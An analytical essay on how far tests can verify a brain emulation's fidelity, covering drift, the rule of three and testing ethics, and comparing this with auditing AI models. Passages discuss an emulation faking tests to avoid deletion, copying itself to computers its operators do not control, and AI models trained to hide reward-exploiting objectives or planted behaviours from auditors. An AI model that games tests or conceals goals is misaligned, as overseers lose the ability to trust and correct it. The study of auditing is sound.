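A frozen emulation would be more impaired than a patient who can't form new memories. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which amnesic patients with hippocampal damage practised a sequence of finger movements. They learned it as well as healthy people did, but didn't show the usual improvement after a night's sleep. A frozen emulation wouldn't learn the sequence at all. According to the memo, it would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

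The operators can easily find this fault by telling the emulation something, distracting it for an hour and then asking about it. A frozen emulation also can't pick up bad habits, because it doesn't learn.

An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules is harder to detect. Suppose its synapses change slightly too much in response to praise and not quite enough in response to embarrassment. On the first day, its knowledge and its dread of being wrong still match the original person's, since they came from the scan. Over the following months, colleagues praise its quick results and sometimes find its mistakes. The praise makes it slightly keener to be quick than the original would have become, and having its mistakes found makes it slightly less careful than she would have become. It would still pass every test in the first week, including a test of whether it can learn.

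The memo argues that this kind of failure is likely. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment activity must be fairly robust. Learning seems much more sensitive to small chemical changes. So an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably stay coherent but change as people do under long-term drug exposure. It would be recognisably the same person, with altered learning, emotional control and personality. It might also end up in states that no living brain can reach, perhaps because parts supplied by gap-filling don't learn as neurons do.

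The supporting evidence includes sleep loss, sedatives and a gene, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### Sleep, sedatives and a much-studied gene

According to the memo, sleep deprivation "profoundly impairs consolidation", the process that makes new memories last, but Newbury and colleagues' figures suggest a milder effect. They combined studies in which people missed at least one whole night's sleep. Missing sleep before learning reduced memory by 0.62 standard deviations, a medium effect, while missing it afterwards, when consolidation should happen, reduced memory by only 0.28. With the smaller effect, someone who had slept would outscore someone who hadn't only about 58% of the time.

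Some of that may have been tiredness during the test, since the effect was smaller when people could catch up on sleep first. The true effects may also be smaller, because Newbury and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and most of the studies were too small to be reliable. A newer analysis, *A systematic and meta-analytic review of the impact of sleep restriction* (Crowley, Alderman and colleagues, 2024), found no such bias. It combined 39 reports on 1,234 people and found that sleeping 3 to 6.5 hours instead of 7 to 11 reduced memory by 0.29 standard deviations.

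Sleep matters for learning, so an emulation will need simulated sleep. One theory is that sleep weakens less-used synapses to make room for new learning, and another is that the sleeping brain replays the day's memories to strengthen them. If either is right, running an emulation without sleep would remove part of its learning rules.

Benzodiazepines are better evidence that one chemical change can disrupt learning. These sedatives act on receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Kaplan and Hunsberger (2023), in *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, review how they can leave people unable to form new memories. A meta-analysis of medical trials in children, *What is the level of evidence for the amnestic effects of sedatives*, found this amnesia in 223 of 418 patients (53%) given a benzodiazepine and 50 of 328 (15%) given a placebo.

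This also exposes a weakness in the memo's argument. The receptors that benzodiazepines act on work within milliseconds, so they are part of the moment-to-moment activity that is supposed to be robust. If changing them stops people from learning, accurate learning rules aren't enough to make an emulation learn correctly, because an error in fast inhibition could also stop it from learning.

Amnesia as severe as this would show up on the first day, so it isn't a good model of slow drift. Long-term benzodiazepine use is a closer comparison. *The Residual Medium and Long-term Cognitive Effects of Benzodiazepine Use* (Crowe and Stranks, 2017) combined 19 studies and found that long-term users did worse on recent memory, working memory and several other abilities. People who had stopped taking the drugs still had problems. But many people take these drugs for anxiety or poor sleep, and those conditions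 might explain part of the difference.

The weakest evidence concerns COMT, the gene for the dopamine-clearing enzyme that Linssen and Koene linked to working memory. Its two common versions differ by a single amino acid. According to the memo, this difference measurably affects cognitive style, but studies that pooled the results mostly found otherwise. *Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive Effects of the Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Gene Val158/108Met Polymorphism* (Barnett and colleagues, 2008) found no link with most of the abilities it examined. The difference in IQ was 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point. The meta-analysis also found publication bias, and effects that shrank as later studies appeared.

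*The Role of COMT Val158Met in Cognition* (Goldman, Weinberger and colleagues, 2008) disputed that conclusion. But *Associations of the COMT Val158Met polymorphism with working memory and intelligence* (Geller, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2017) later combined 58 studies of healthy people and again found no substantial effect, though it could have missed a very small one. The evidence from brain imaging is less clear. *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2009) reported a large effect on activity in the front of the brain, while *Lack of meta-analytic evidence for an impact of COMT Val158Met genotype* (Nickl-Jockschat, Janouschek and colleagues, 2015) found no evidence of such an effect in working memory tasks.

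People therefore seem to tolerate differences in COMT well, which counts somewhat against the memo's argument. But an emulation might not. People have their version of the enzyme from birth, and their brains may adjust to it as they grow. An emulation with the wrong version would have a brain that had adjusted to the other one.

The memo is right that small chemical changes can affect learning, but the evidence doesn't show how large the effect of a typical modelling error would be. Most of it is about memory rather than character. Patients who began gambling while taking dopamine drugs, often after more than a year, are better examples of slow changes in character.

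### A simple model of drift

Slow drift can be dangerous even when each day's error is tiny, because errors in the same direction add up faster than random ones. Suppose a researcher's carefulness score changes a little each day for two reasons. Random variation makes the researcher more careful on some days and less on others, and a wrong learning rule adds a constant bias.

Random daily changes partly cancel out, so if their typical size is σ, their typical total after *t* days is σ√*t*. A bias of *b* per day adds up to *b* × *t*. The table uses σ = 0.02 and *b* = 0.005, both in standard deviations of carefulness across people.

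| Days | Typical random change | Change from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

On the first day, the bias is a quarter of the size of the random change. They are equal after 16 days, and after 400 days the bias is five times the size of the random change. A fall of 2 standard deviations would take someone of average carefulness below about 98% of people. An emulation running at five times human speed would fall that far in 80 calendar days.

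A two-week trial would almost certainly miss this bias, which would have reached only 0.07 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is less than one point. The trial could still show that the emulation forms memories, keeps them overnight and builds on them the following week. If it can detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations, it will also catch a severe bias, one above about 0.014 standard deviations a day.

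But a bias just below that limit would accumulate to 5.7 standard deviations after 400 days. Passing a two-week trial therefore does almost nothing to rule out a large divergence over a year.

The straight line is only an assumption. Real neurons adjust to keep their activity near a target, so a bias might level off well before 2 standard deviations. It might also speed up, if a less careful researcher has fewer of the experiences that teach care, or it might not begin for months. A short trial can't distinguish these possibilities.

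### How much people change anyway

Drift matters only if it exceeds the change that operators should expect in any living researcher. *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), an analysis of a long-running German survey, cites findings that people's scores on personality traits correlate at over 0.9 with their scores a year later. If the correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of people's changes, relative to one another, is:

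√(2 × (1 − *r*))

For *r* = 0.9, this is 0.45. After a year, the random part of the drift model comes to 0.38, about the size of ordinary human change, and the bias comes to 1.8, far outside the normal range. But even with perfect measurements, the bias alone would take about two months to exceed the range that covers 95% of ordinary change. Before then, a drifting emulation would look like a person who had changed slightly more than usual.

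Over many years, the model probably exaggerates how much people's personalities change. The same analysis cites an estimate that about 70% of the reliable variation in personality is lasting. If so, the correlation never falls much below 0.7, and the typical change levels off at about 0.77 standard deviations. The random part of the model would exceed that level in about four years and keep growing.

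Researchers disagree about whether people return to a personal set point. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* combined 229 studies of 230,492 people and found that the longer the interval, the more people differed in how they had changed. They differed most in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. A dread of being wrong is probably closer to neuroticism than to any other broad trait, so the trait that most needs watching in an emulation may also have the widest range of normal change.

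Narrow traits are harder to judge than broad ones. In *Personality stability and change*, Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues (2022) combined studies that followed people over time and found that narrow traits were less stable. Carefulness about suspicious results is a very narrow trait. Age may also matter. Several studies suggest that stability rises until midlife and falls in old age, although Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* that others haven't found this pattern. It is therefore sensible to compare the emulation with people of the original's age who took the same specific tests.

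Values need a separate baseline, since two people with similar personalities can want different things. A team could follow working researchers for several years and record how often they change their minds about questions such as when to delay a paper. Even stable values would produce noisy data, as the repeated survey in Park and colleagues' study showed.

A baseline shows how much people usually change, but not how this person would have changed. She might have become more cautious after an embarrassing retraction, or lost interest in safety research, and nobody can observe that once the original is gone. If she had taken the same tests every year for a decade before the scan, the team would at least know whether she was already becoming more or less careful. But that trend might not have continued, and it would include no data from her life as software.

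A changed emulation isn't necessarily faulty, because researchers are supposed to change their minds when they learn something. If the emulation stops rechecking a certain kind of result after finding 50 in a row correct, the original researcher might well have done the same. If it also becomes less careful about everything else, a wrong learning rule is a more likely cause.

### Testing again, running copies and starting over

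The simplest response is to repeat the tests. Each month, the team could give the battery to a copy started from the latest saved state, so that the working emulation never sees the questions. A week of testing would cost $1.3 million to $6.7 million, according to the memo's figures. Shutting the copy down afterwards raises the same ethical problem as deleting a deliberately altered one.

The team has to compare each result with the original's reference record. Suppose it instead compares the emulation with how it was 10 days earlier and accepts any change under 0.2 standard deviations. The bias in the table adds 0.05 every 10 days, so the emulation would pass 40 times in a row and end up 2 standard deviations from where it began. Using the reference record would reveal that change, but not whether the original would have changed too. Monthly tests would also miss changes in anything the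 battery doesn't cover.

Parallel runs show how much of the change is due to chance. A team could start ten copies from one saved state, give them different projects and test them all after 400 days. In the model, their scores would typically differ from their average by about 0.4, much as people's do. Comparing the copies only with one another would reveal nothing wrong, because all ten share the same wrong learning rule and have moved 2 standard deviations in the same direction.

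Comparing their average with the starting score would show that shared movement but not its cause, since life as software might make anyone less careful. Ten runs of 400 days would cost roughly $770 million to $3.8 billion. A single run would cost a tenth of that and would probably be enough to show a bias this large.

Giving the copies different learning rules would be more informative. If biologists can't decide between three versions of a rule, the team could build an emulation with each version and give all three the same year of work. If all three end up equally careful, the choice of version may not matter for this trait. If one becomes reckless, the team can't trust any of them for a year until somebody finds out which version is right. This method would still miss an error that all three versions share.

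Restarting from a saved state is the only one of these responses that removes drift. If the operators restart the emulation every 10 days, the bias in the model never exceeds 0.05. But the emulation also loses everything it learned in those 10 days. Any notes it left would have the same limits as a frozen emulation's. An emulated researcher who needs two weeks to master a new method would never get to use it. Restarting also doesn't correct errors in the saved state itself.

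A longer interval between restarts allows more learning and more drift. If the team can accept a bias of 0.3 standard deviations, and the bias grows by 0.005 a day, it could let the emulation work for 60 days between restarts. But the team doesn't know the true rate. To estimate it, the team could give one test copy 400 days of practice work and measure how quickly its scores move. At five times human speed, that would take 80 calendar days and cost about $77 million. The working copies could then restart well before the point at which the test copy began to go wrong, provided that their own work doesn't change them faster than practice changed the test copy.

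## What passing the tests cannot rule out

If an emulation matches its original on every test and still matches her after months of work, its operators have good evidence that it is faithful, but not proof. An unfaithful system could have given the same answers. The emulation might make harmful choices so rarely that none came up in testing. It may also have wanted badly to pass, which could have changed how it behaved during the tests.

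### A box that turns red on the 1,001st press

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines if the experimenter can only give it inputs and record its outputs. Some different machine would always have given exactly the same outputs, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

A box with one button and one lamp shows why. Someone presses the button 1,000 times, and the lamp turns green every time. The lamp may turn green on every future press, or the box may count the presses and turn the lamp red on the 1,001st. Another green result would rule out that counter, but not one that turns the lamp red on the 1,002nd press. Testing from saved states doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem also covers experiments on many copies of a machine that all start in the same state.

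Knowing something about the box helps. Counting takes memory, so a box with only 100 possible internal states can't count to 1,000. By the 100th press it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it can only repeat itself, so if the lamp was green on each of the first 100 presses, it will always be green. Opening the box would also settle the matter if it plainly contains no counter.

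An emulation has a finite number of states, but far too many for tests to cover. A single kilobyte of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the visible universe, and storing the emulation's synapses takes petabytes. Examining the emulation's internals is more promising, and perturbation tests rule out some copies that ordinary observation can't. But nobody can yet predict a brain's future choices from its parameters.

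Moore's theorem shows only that a deceptive twin is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one by accident. It applies just as well to a lift or a trusted colleague. A receptor that is slightly too weak would probably affect many decisions a little. It wouldn't leave 1,000 decisions untouched and then ruin the next one. That pattern is more likely to come from something that keeps track of its situation and waits, as a person can. The theorem alone is therefore a weak reason to distrust an emulation, though it matters more if the emulation has something to hide.

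### Harmful choices too rare to show up

A more practical worry is that the emulation makes a disastrous choice once in many thousands of decisions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a rate of 3%.

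The next table applies the rule to an emulation that has made no harmful choices in testing. The costs are based on an assumed ten minutes per trial and the sceptical LessWrong memo's figures for an hour of emulated work.

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Resulting risk of at least one harmful choice in the next 1,000 | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 95% | $1.3 million to $6.7 million |
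| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 26% | $13 million to $67 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $400 million to $2 billion |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $4 billion to $20 billion |

Ten copies of an emulation, each making 20 important decisions a day, would make 1,000 in five days. Over a year, even if each decision had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful decision would be about 52%.

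Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. Some aircraft systems must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that someone testing one such system should expect to wait over a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

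Butler and Finelli found a possible exception. Even extreme reliability can be measured if a system rarely receives inputs in real use but testers can run each one very quickly. An emulation meets the first condition, because a researcher makes far fewer decisions per hour than a flight computer. It doesn't really meet the second, because it may run no more than five times faster than the researcher did, so a decision that took her ten minutes would take at least two minutes to test.

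Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after so short a test, the observer would essentially have to be confident of them before the test.

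A team would already know how the original behaved for decades and how closely the emulation matches her. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has never happened, people should use everything they know about it. Relying on the 95% bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions, because the bound is close to a worst case.

A risk estimate that includes the team's prior belief can be far below the limit given by the rule of three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team thinks there is a 5% chance of a copying error that causes a harmful choice once in 10,000 decisions, and that an emulation without the error makes no harmful choices. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the emulation has the error falls to 1.9%, and the risk of a harmful choice over the next 1,000 decisions is about 0.2%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of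 26% for the same 1,000 decisions. If the team had started at 50%, it would estimate the risk at 2.6%.

The conclusion then depends on whether the 5% is justified. Copying a known person is an advantage here, because her history can provide evidence that no practical number of trials could. But her history is evidence about the copy only to the extent that the copy is faithful.

A good record with earlier emulations would still leave some doubt about the next one. For someone who starts with no opinion about a method, *n* successes in *n* attempts give an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. After ten faithful emulations, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini add that the new case has to be similar to the old ones. Nobody has a good measure of similarity for people's brains, and they say the same is true for software.

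If a harmful choice turns up and the team corrects the model, the team has to start counting again, because the correction may have caused a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and only another long clean run would show that the repair hadn't.

### Why 300,000 runs may count for much less

The rule of three requires independent trials, and runs from one saved state aren't independent, as the reasoning-test example showed. If the operators also repeat the question and the model's random noise exactly, the emulation will give the same answer every time, so a million runs will provide no more evidence than one.

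Changing the questions helps only partly. Suppose the emulation makes harmful choices only when it is exhausted and resentful. If the tests start from a state saved on a calm morning, 300,000 different questions may never reveal those choices.

If the team tests 60 states saved on different simulated days and finds nothing wrong, up to 5% of the emulation's other states could still be dangerous, by the rule of three. All 60 states also come from the same scan and share any error in it, so the team can't learn from them how often the copying method itself goes wrong.

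Shared faults also weaken the safeguard of having three copies decide separately and following the majority. If each copy is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. If the copies always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong once in 1,000 decisions, as often as a single copy.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a famous test of whether separately written programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli describe. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never meet tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Three copies of one researcher would have far more in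 common than 27 programs by different people.

The tests also have to resemble the work the emulation will do. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is specific to the setting it runs in, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability in one setting from tests in another. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fault in an emulation might likewise appear only in a rare circumstance, such as its first real chance to copy itself to a computer that its operators don't control. Testers could simulate that chance, but the test would be good only if the emulation believed the chance was real.

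The tests also depend on graders recognising harmful choices. If they notice only half of them, the upper bound on the rate of harmful choices doubles, and the team needs 600,000 clean trials instead of 300,000 to bring it back down. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging the answers had become more important. If there is a 1% chance that the simulated office is so unconvincing that the results mean nothing, more trials in the same office can't remove that chance.

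Such doubts have a practical basis. Strigini observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

Stress tests are more informative for an emulation than for ordinary software. Engineers can load a bridge more heavily than any traffic will and then trust it under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for programs, which can fail on one particular combination of inputs without being under unusual strain. People are somewhat more like bridges, because most behave worse when they are tired, frightened or tempted, and usually worse still as the pressure increases. If an emulation stays honest when it is tired, frightened and offered something it badly wants, it will probably stay honest under ordinary conditions. But some people would refuse a large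 bribe and still fiddle small expenses, so the team would need to test minor temptations as well.

Employers don't require 300,000 error-free trials before hiring someone. They accept the uncertainty and limit what each employee can do alone. The same approach would work for an emulation whose mistakes other people can catch and reverse. It would work less well if many copies worked at once, because they could all make the same mistake.

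### An emulation that wants to pass

The emulation may know that its job, or its continued existence, depends on the result, which would give it a motive to hide a change in itself. Some AI systems already recognise when they are being tested, and an emulated researcher who remembers agreeing to the test certainly would.

People can shift their scores on personality questionnaires quite easily. In 1999 Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones combined experiments in which psychologists told people to make a good impression. The fakers scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than a separate group that answered honestly. When the same people answered both ways, the difference was 0.70.

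Real job applicants do something similar without instructions. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies in which people took a test once as applicants and once when little depended on the result. Their scores were moderately higher and slightly less varied when they were applying. In other meta-analyses, which compared applicants with people who weren't applying, the average differences range from 0.30 to 0.70. The difference tends to be especially large for conscientiousness, the trait closest to a researcher's carefulness.

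On a test with a standard deviation of 10, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is 5 points. That is more than the 3-point margin in the earlier example, so an emulation that had become 5 points less careful could fake the original's score. Because it remembers being her, it could answer every question about caution by recalling what she used to say.

Faking matters less in hiring than in a fidelity test, because employers mainly want to rank applicants. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared how well personality scores predicted outcomes in 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. For at least one of the five broad traits, the correlations between scores and outcomes differed by an average of only 0.05. If every applicant exaggerates by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. But a fidelity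 test compares one emulation's score with a fixed target, so the same exaggeration can change the result.

The original may have exaggerated how careful she was, too. Like any applicant, she had a reason to do so if she wanted the project to choose her. A faithful emulation that answered more honestly than she had would then seem less careful than she did and fail the tests.

She should therefore take some tests when her place on the project depends on the results and others when nothing is at stake. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much she exaggerates, and the team can compare the emulation with her under similar pressure. The order should vary, since Hu and Connelly found a larger effect when people took the high-stakes test first.

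Restarting the emulation from the same saved state before each round removes practice effects, because it can't remember earlier rounds or learn from them which answers the testers like. But it also starts each round with the same wish to pass. If it decides to flatter the testers in the first round, it will probably do so again in the 10,000th, so averaging the rounds won't remove the bias.

If the operators adjust the emulation after each failure and try again until it passes, they may select a version that is good at the test instead of one that is faithful. If each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing and the operators try 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The final version needs new tests that had no part in choosing it.

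Some tests are much harder to fake than a questionnaire. An emulation can pretend to be worse at spotting errors than it is, but not better. Few people could deliberately match how much faster the original person's eyes moved when the reward was larger. Keeping up an act through months of ordinary work, with hidden tests at unpredictable times, would be tiring, though some people have kept up an act for years. Psychologists have tried to make questionnaires harder to fake by asking people to choose between equally flattering descriptions. In a 2005 study by Neil Christiansen and colleagues, this reduced the effect of faking from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.26.

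The team could also weaken the motive by promising the original, before the scan, that no emulation will be deleted for failing, and that a failed one will either live in a pleasant simulated world or be stored until someone can repair it. She could check the contract with her own lawyer, and the emulation would remember doing so. It would still have reasons to want the job, but its survival would no longer depend on its answers.

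### The moral cost of mass testing

If the emulation is a person, hundreds of thousands of trials could be a serious wrong even if every one goes well. 300,000 trials would add up to nearly six years of experience if each lasted ten minutes, and 34 years if each lasted an hour. The most informative trials would include fear, temptation and false beliefs about what is at stake.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. A company tests her in simulated worlds and tricks her into thinking she has escaped. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold, and it deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment would probably wrong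 her, including deception, confinement, suffering and destruction.

They also explain why the deception is hard to avoid. Emma could behave well in the laboratory just to get out, so the company has to make her believe she is already free. The tests above have the same problem. An honest tester would tell the emulation which of its choices are real, but would then learn only how it behaves when it knows it is being watched.

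Bradley and Saad don't need to assume that Emma is conscious. They think it is reasonable to put the chance that an emulation has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable on current evidence to put the chance that it has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. Even a 1% chance would be enough for their argument, because the testing involves so many copies and so much time. They compare that chance with the far lower risks that people let airlines and drink companies impose on customers.

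Ending a ten-minute run may not be like killing someone. Patients under some sedatives talk to their doctors and remember nothing afterwards, and nobody thinks a person has died. If an emulation started from the same saved state goes on to live a full life, the deleted ten minutes might be a similar gap in memory. Bradley and Saad accept that a person may survive having memories erased, but they think deleting a whole copy is different, because nothing of it remains. The comparison with sedation is fairly persuasive for a ten-minute run, but much less so for a copy that has worked for 400 days and made friends.

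Keeping every copy in storage wouldn't fully solve this. Bradley and Saad object that it would mean creating more people under bad conditions, and somebody would eventually have to decide what happened to them. A happy life for the final emulation also wouldn't make up for what the others went through, because benefiting one person doesn't compensate another who was wronged.

Bradley and Saad doubt that a company can justify testing as a way to protect everyone else from a dangerous emulation. They argue that the danger exists only because the company created her, so it can hardly claim self-defence. They are also suspicious of harming a few for the greater good, because people have so often used that argument to justify atrocities. They conclude that developers should delay building such systems until they have dealt with these problems. They don't claim that ethical testing is impossible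 or recommend releasing emulations untested.

Consent justifies testing a copy of one person better than it justifies testing Emma. Nobody existed beforehand who could agree on Emma's behalf, and the company shaped the attitudes that would make her agree later. The researcher being copied can read the full test plan, take a year to think about it and refuse. She can agree to a period of deception without knowing when it will come, much as volunteers in drug trials accept that they may get a placebo. But her consent needs to meet a high standard because the tests are mainly for other people's benefit. Bradley and Saad note that doctors require stronger evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment.

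Her consent still leaves two problems. One is that people can change their minds. A volunteer in a medical study may leave at any time, and the emulation may find the tests much worse than the original expected. If it asks to stop, the operators don't regain its consent by restarting it from a point before it objected, because that only erases the refusal.

The other problem is that her consent carries most weight for a faithful copy, which remembers giving it and probably still agrees with her reasons. A badly distorted copy may have different wishes, and it may suffer in ways she never imagined. The operators can't know which kind they have until they have done at least some testing.

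Testers could reduce the harm to emulations by starting with short, harmless tests and moving on to distressing ones only with copies that pass. They could also ask the emulation at the start of each run whether it is willing to continue, and end the whole series if a set share of runs refuse. Both rules would leave them with less evidence, and the remaining runs would come from the states in which the emulation was most cooperative and least likely to do harm.

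## Is an emulation easier to verify than an aligned AI?

An hour of an emulated researcher's work would cost thousands of times as much as an hour of an AI agent's, so emulation would make sense only if people could trust it more than the agent. Nobody can be certain that an AI is aligned with its developers' intentions or that an emulation is faithful, so the useful comparison is how much doubt remains about each after it passes its tests.

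### Two quantities

The remaining doubt depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious fault before anyone tests it, and β (beta) the chance that a faulty system passes anyway. If sound systems always pass, the chance that a system is faulty even though it passed is:

*p*β ÷ (*p*β + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is the share of all systems that are faulty and pass. The denominator is the share that pass, whether faulty or not. The three cases below use invented numbers.

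| System | *p* | β | Chance of a fault after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| AI | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Emulation from a better copying method | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The first emulation is much easier to verify than the AI, since its tests catch four in five faulty copies and the AI's tests catch only half of faulty AIs. The AI is still the safer choice because it was less likely to be faulty before testing. With these values of β, the emulation would become the safer choice if a better copying method brought its *p* below about 22%.

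So the question of which is easier to verify concerns only β, and answering it doesn't settle which to trust.

The formula also overrates strict tests, because a perfect copy can fail a test with a tight equivalence margin about half the time. If half of all sound emulations failed, the 8% in the first row would rise to 15%, because fewer sound emulations would pass. A stricter test should also let fewer faulty emulations through, so a team has to count both effects.

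### A known person to compare with

An emulation's biggest advantage is that testers can compare it with the original person. For example, they can see whether it rechecks as many borderline results as that person did. AI developers can write down how they want a model to behave, but no document covers every case, and a model has no trusted original whose choices could settle the rest.

People who test an emulation can also start with the familiar failings of human researchers, such as vanity, laziness and fear of the boss, whereas AI auditors often have to work out what kind of fault to look for. Living people provide evidence about *p* too. Thiergart pointed out in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* that there are a great many of them and that their behaviour helps predict how a faithful copy would turn out.

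An emulation would also get its values from the scan, so nobody would have to define or reward them. Training, by contrast, rewards an AI for behaviour that its graders approve of, so the AI may learn to do what looks good to them. Another participant in the dialogue described this as the difference between induction and deduction. A network trained on examples has to infer a general rule, and many rules fit the same examples. If a team had copied the physical processes that produce a person's behaviour, it could derive the behaviour from them without relying on how a learning system generalises. This is a good argument for a complete copy, but it gets weaker with every process the builders had to estimate.

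But comparing an emulation with its original can't reveal a fault they share. The sceptical LessWrong memo also says it is doubtful that people are as trustworthy as a carefully designed AI, and even less obvious that a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in an emulation's extremely unusual circumstances.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a serious copying error, a 5% chance that the original person was never trustworthy, and a 10% chance that life as software would corrupt even a good person. If these are independent, *p* is about 23%. Suppose also that comparing the emulation with the original catches four-fifths of copying errors but neither of the other faults. An emulation that passes then still has a 16% chance of a fault, so the comparison has removed less than a third of the risk. To reduce the rest, the team would have to vet the original and watch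 how the emulation behaves at work.

### When gap-filling makes the emulation part AI

One critic of emulation research accepts that a true copy of a human would be mostly aligned and might even be worth the risks, but objects that researchers will probably get stuck before they produce one. A half-finished emulation would show AI companies how to copy some of the brain's abilities without giving anyone a trustworthy person, so the critic thinks the research would do harm unless it almost completely succeeded. The critic isn't a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as recent, but part of the argument applies to any incomplete emulation, whatever one thinks of the research in general.

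Builders who use gap-filling may adjust the parts they filled in until the whole system works. The critic argues that this weakens the case for trusting the result, because it is much easier to measure whether a system is useful than whether it is human. Training would tend to find some mechanism that does the job, and there is no reason it should be the brain's. The emulation would become more capable but little or no more faithful.

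The critic's example is a system that behaves just like a human for about 30 seconds. Its builders have replaced the brain's slower learning rules with trained substitutes that learn equally well but in a different way. As the system applies these substitutes to everything that happens to it, its mind gradually becomes alien, though there might be nothing to notice in the short run.

The critic thinks an emulation with seriously distorted values could probably still work, because a project can achieve either usefulness or decency without the other. Patient EVR's high test scores support this. Builders will keep adjusting a model until it can do its job, so its success is weak evidence that its values match the original person's.

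Gap-filling can increase both *p* and β. It increases *p* because the supplied parts are guesses. It increases β if the builders trained those parts on the same sort of behaviour that the testers measure, since a faulty emulation will then have learned to pass. For the first emulation in the table, *p* is 30% and β is 20%, so the chance of a fault after passing is 8%. If training raises β to 60%, that chance rises to 20%. If *p* also rises to 50%, it reaches 38%. Recordings of brain activity wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, since very different circuits can produce the same activity.

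Much depends on what the builders train the missing parts to do. In the dialogue's safer proposal for membrane proteins, researchers would measure both the shapes and the receptors of cells in samples from every brain area, then train a model to predict receptors from shapes. They would use this "Rosetta stone" to estimate the receptors in a full scan that showed only shapes. The model would be trained on measurements, not rewarded for sounding sensible, so its errors would be ordinary measurement errors that the team could check against fresh tissue.

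That approach is hardest to apply to the slow learning rules, because there is so little data on them. If builders fill in those rules by training on overall behaviour, they have made a hybrid of a person and an AI, and they will need AI auditing methods to check it.

### Finding planted faults in AI models

AI auditors can measure β by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether other people can find it, which emulation researchers can't do yet. The planted fault is a positive control, like those proposed for motivation tests.

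In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Teams who didn't know this objective then tried to find it, and three of the four succeeded. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* reports that two of the useful methods were breaking the model's internal activity into recognisable features and prompting it to speak as someone other than the usual assistant.

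Three out of four is encouraging, but with so few teams, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version with 56 models and an AI agent as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model at length and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

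| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

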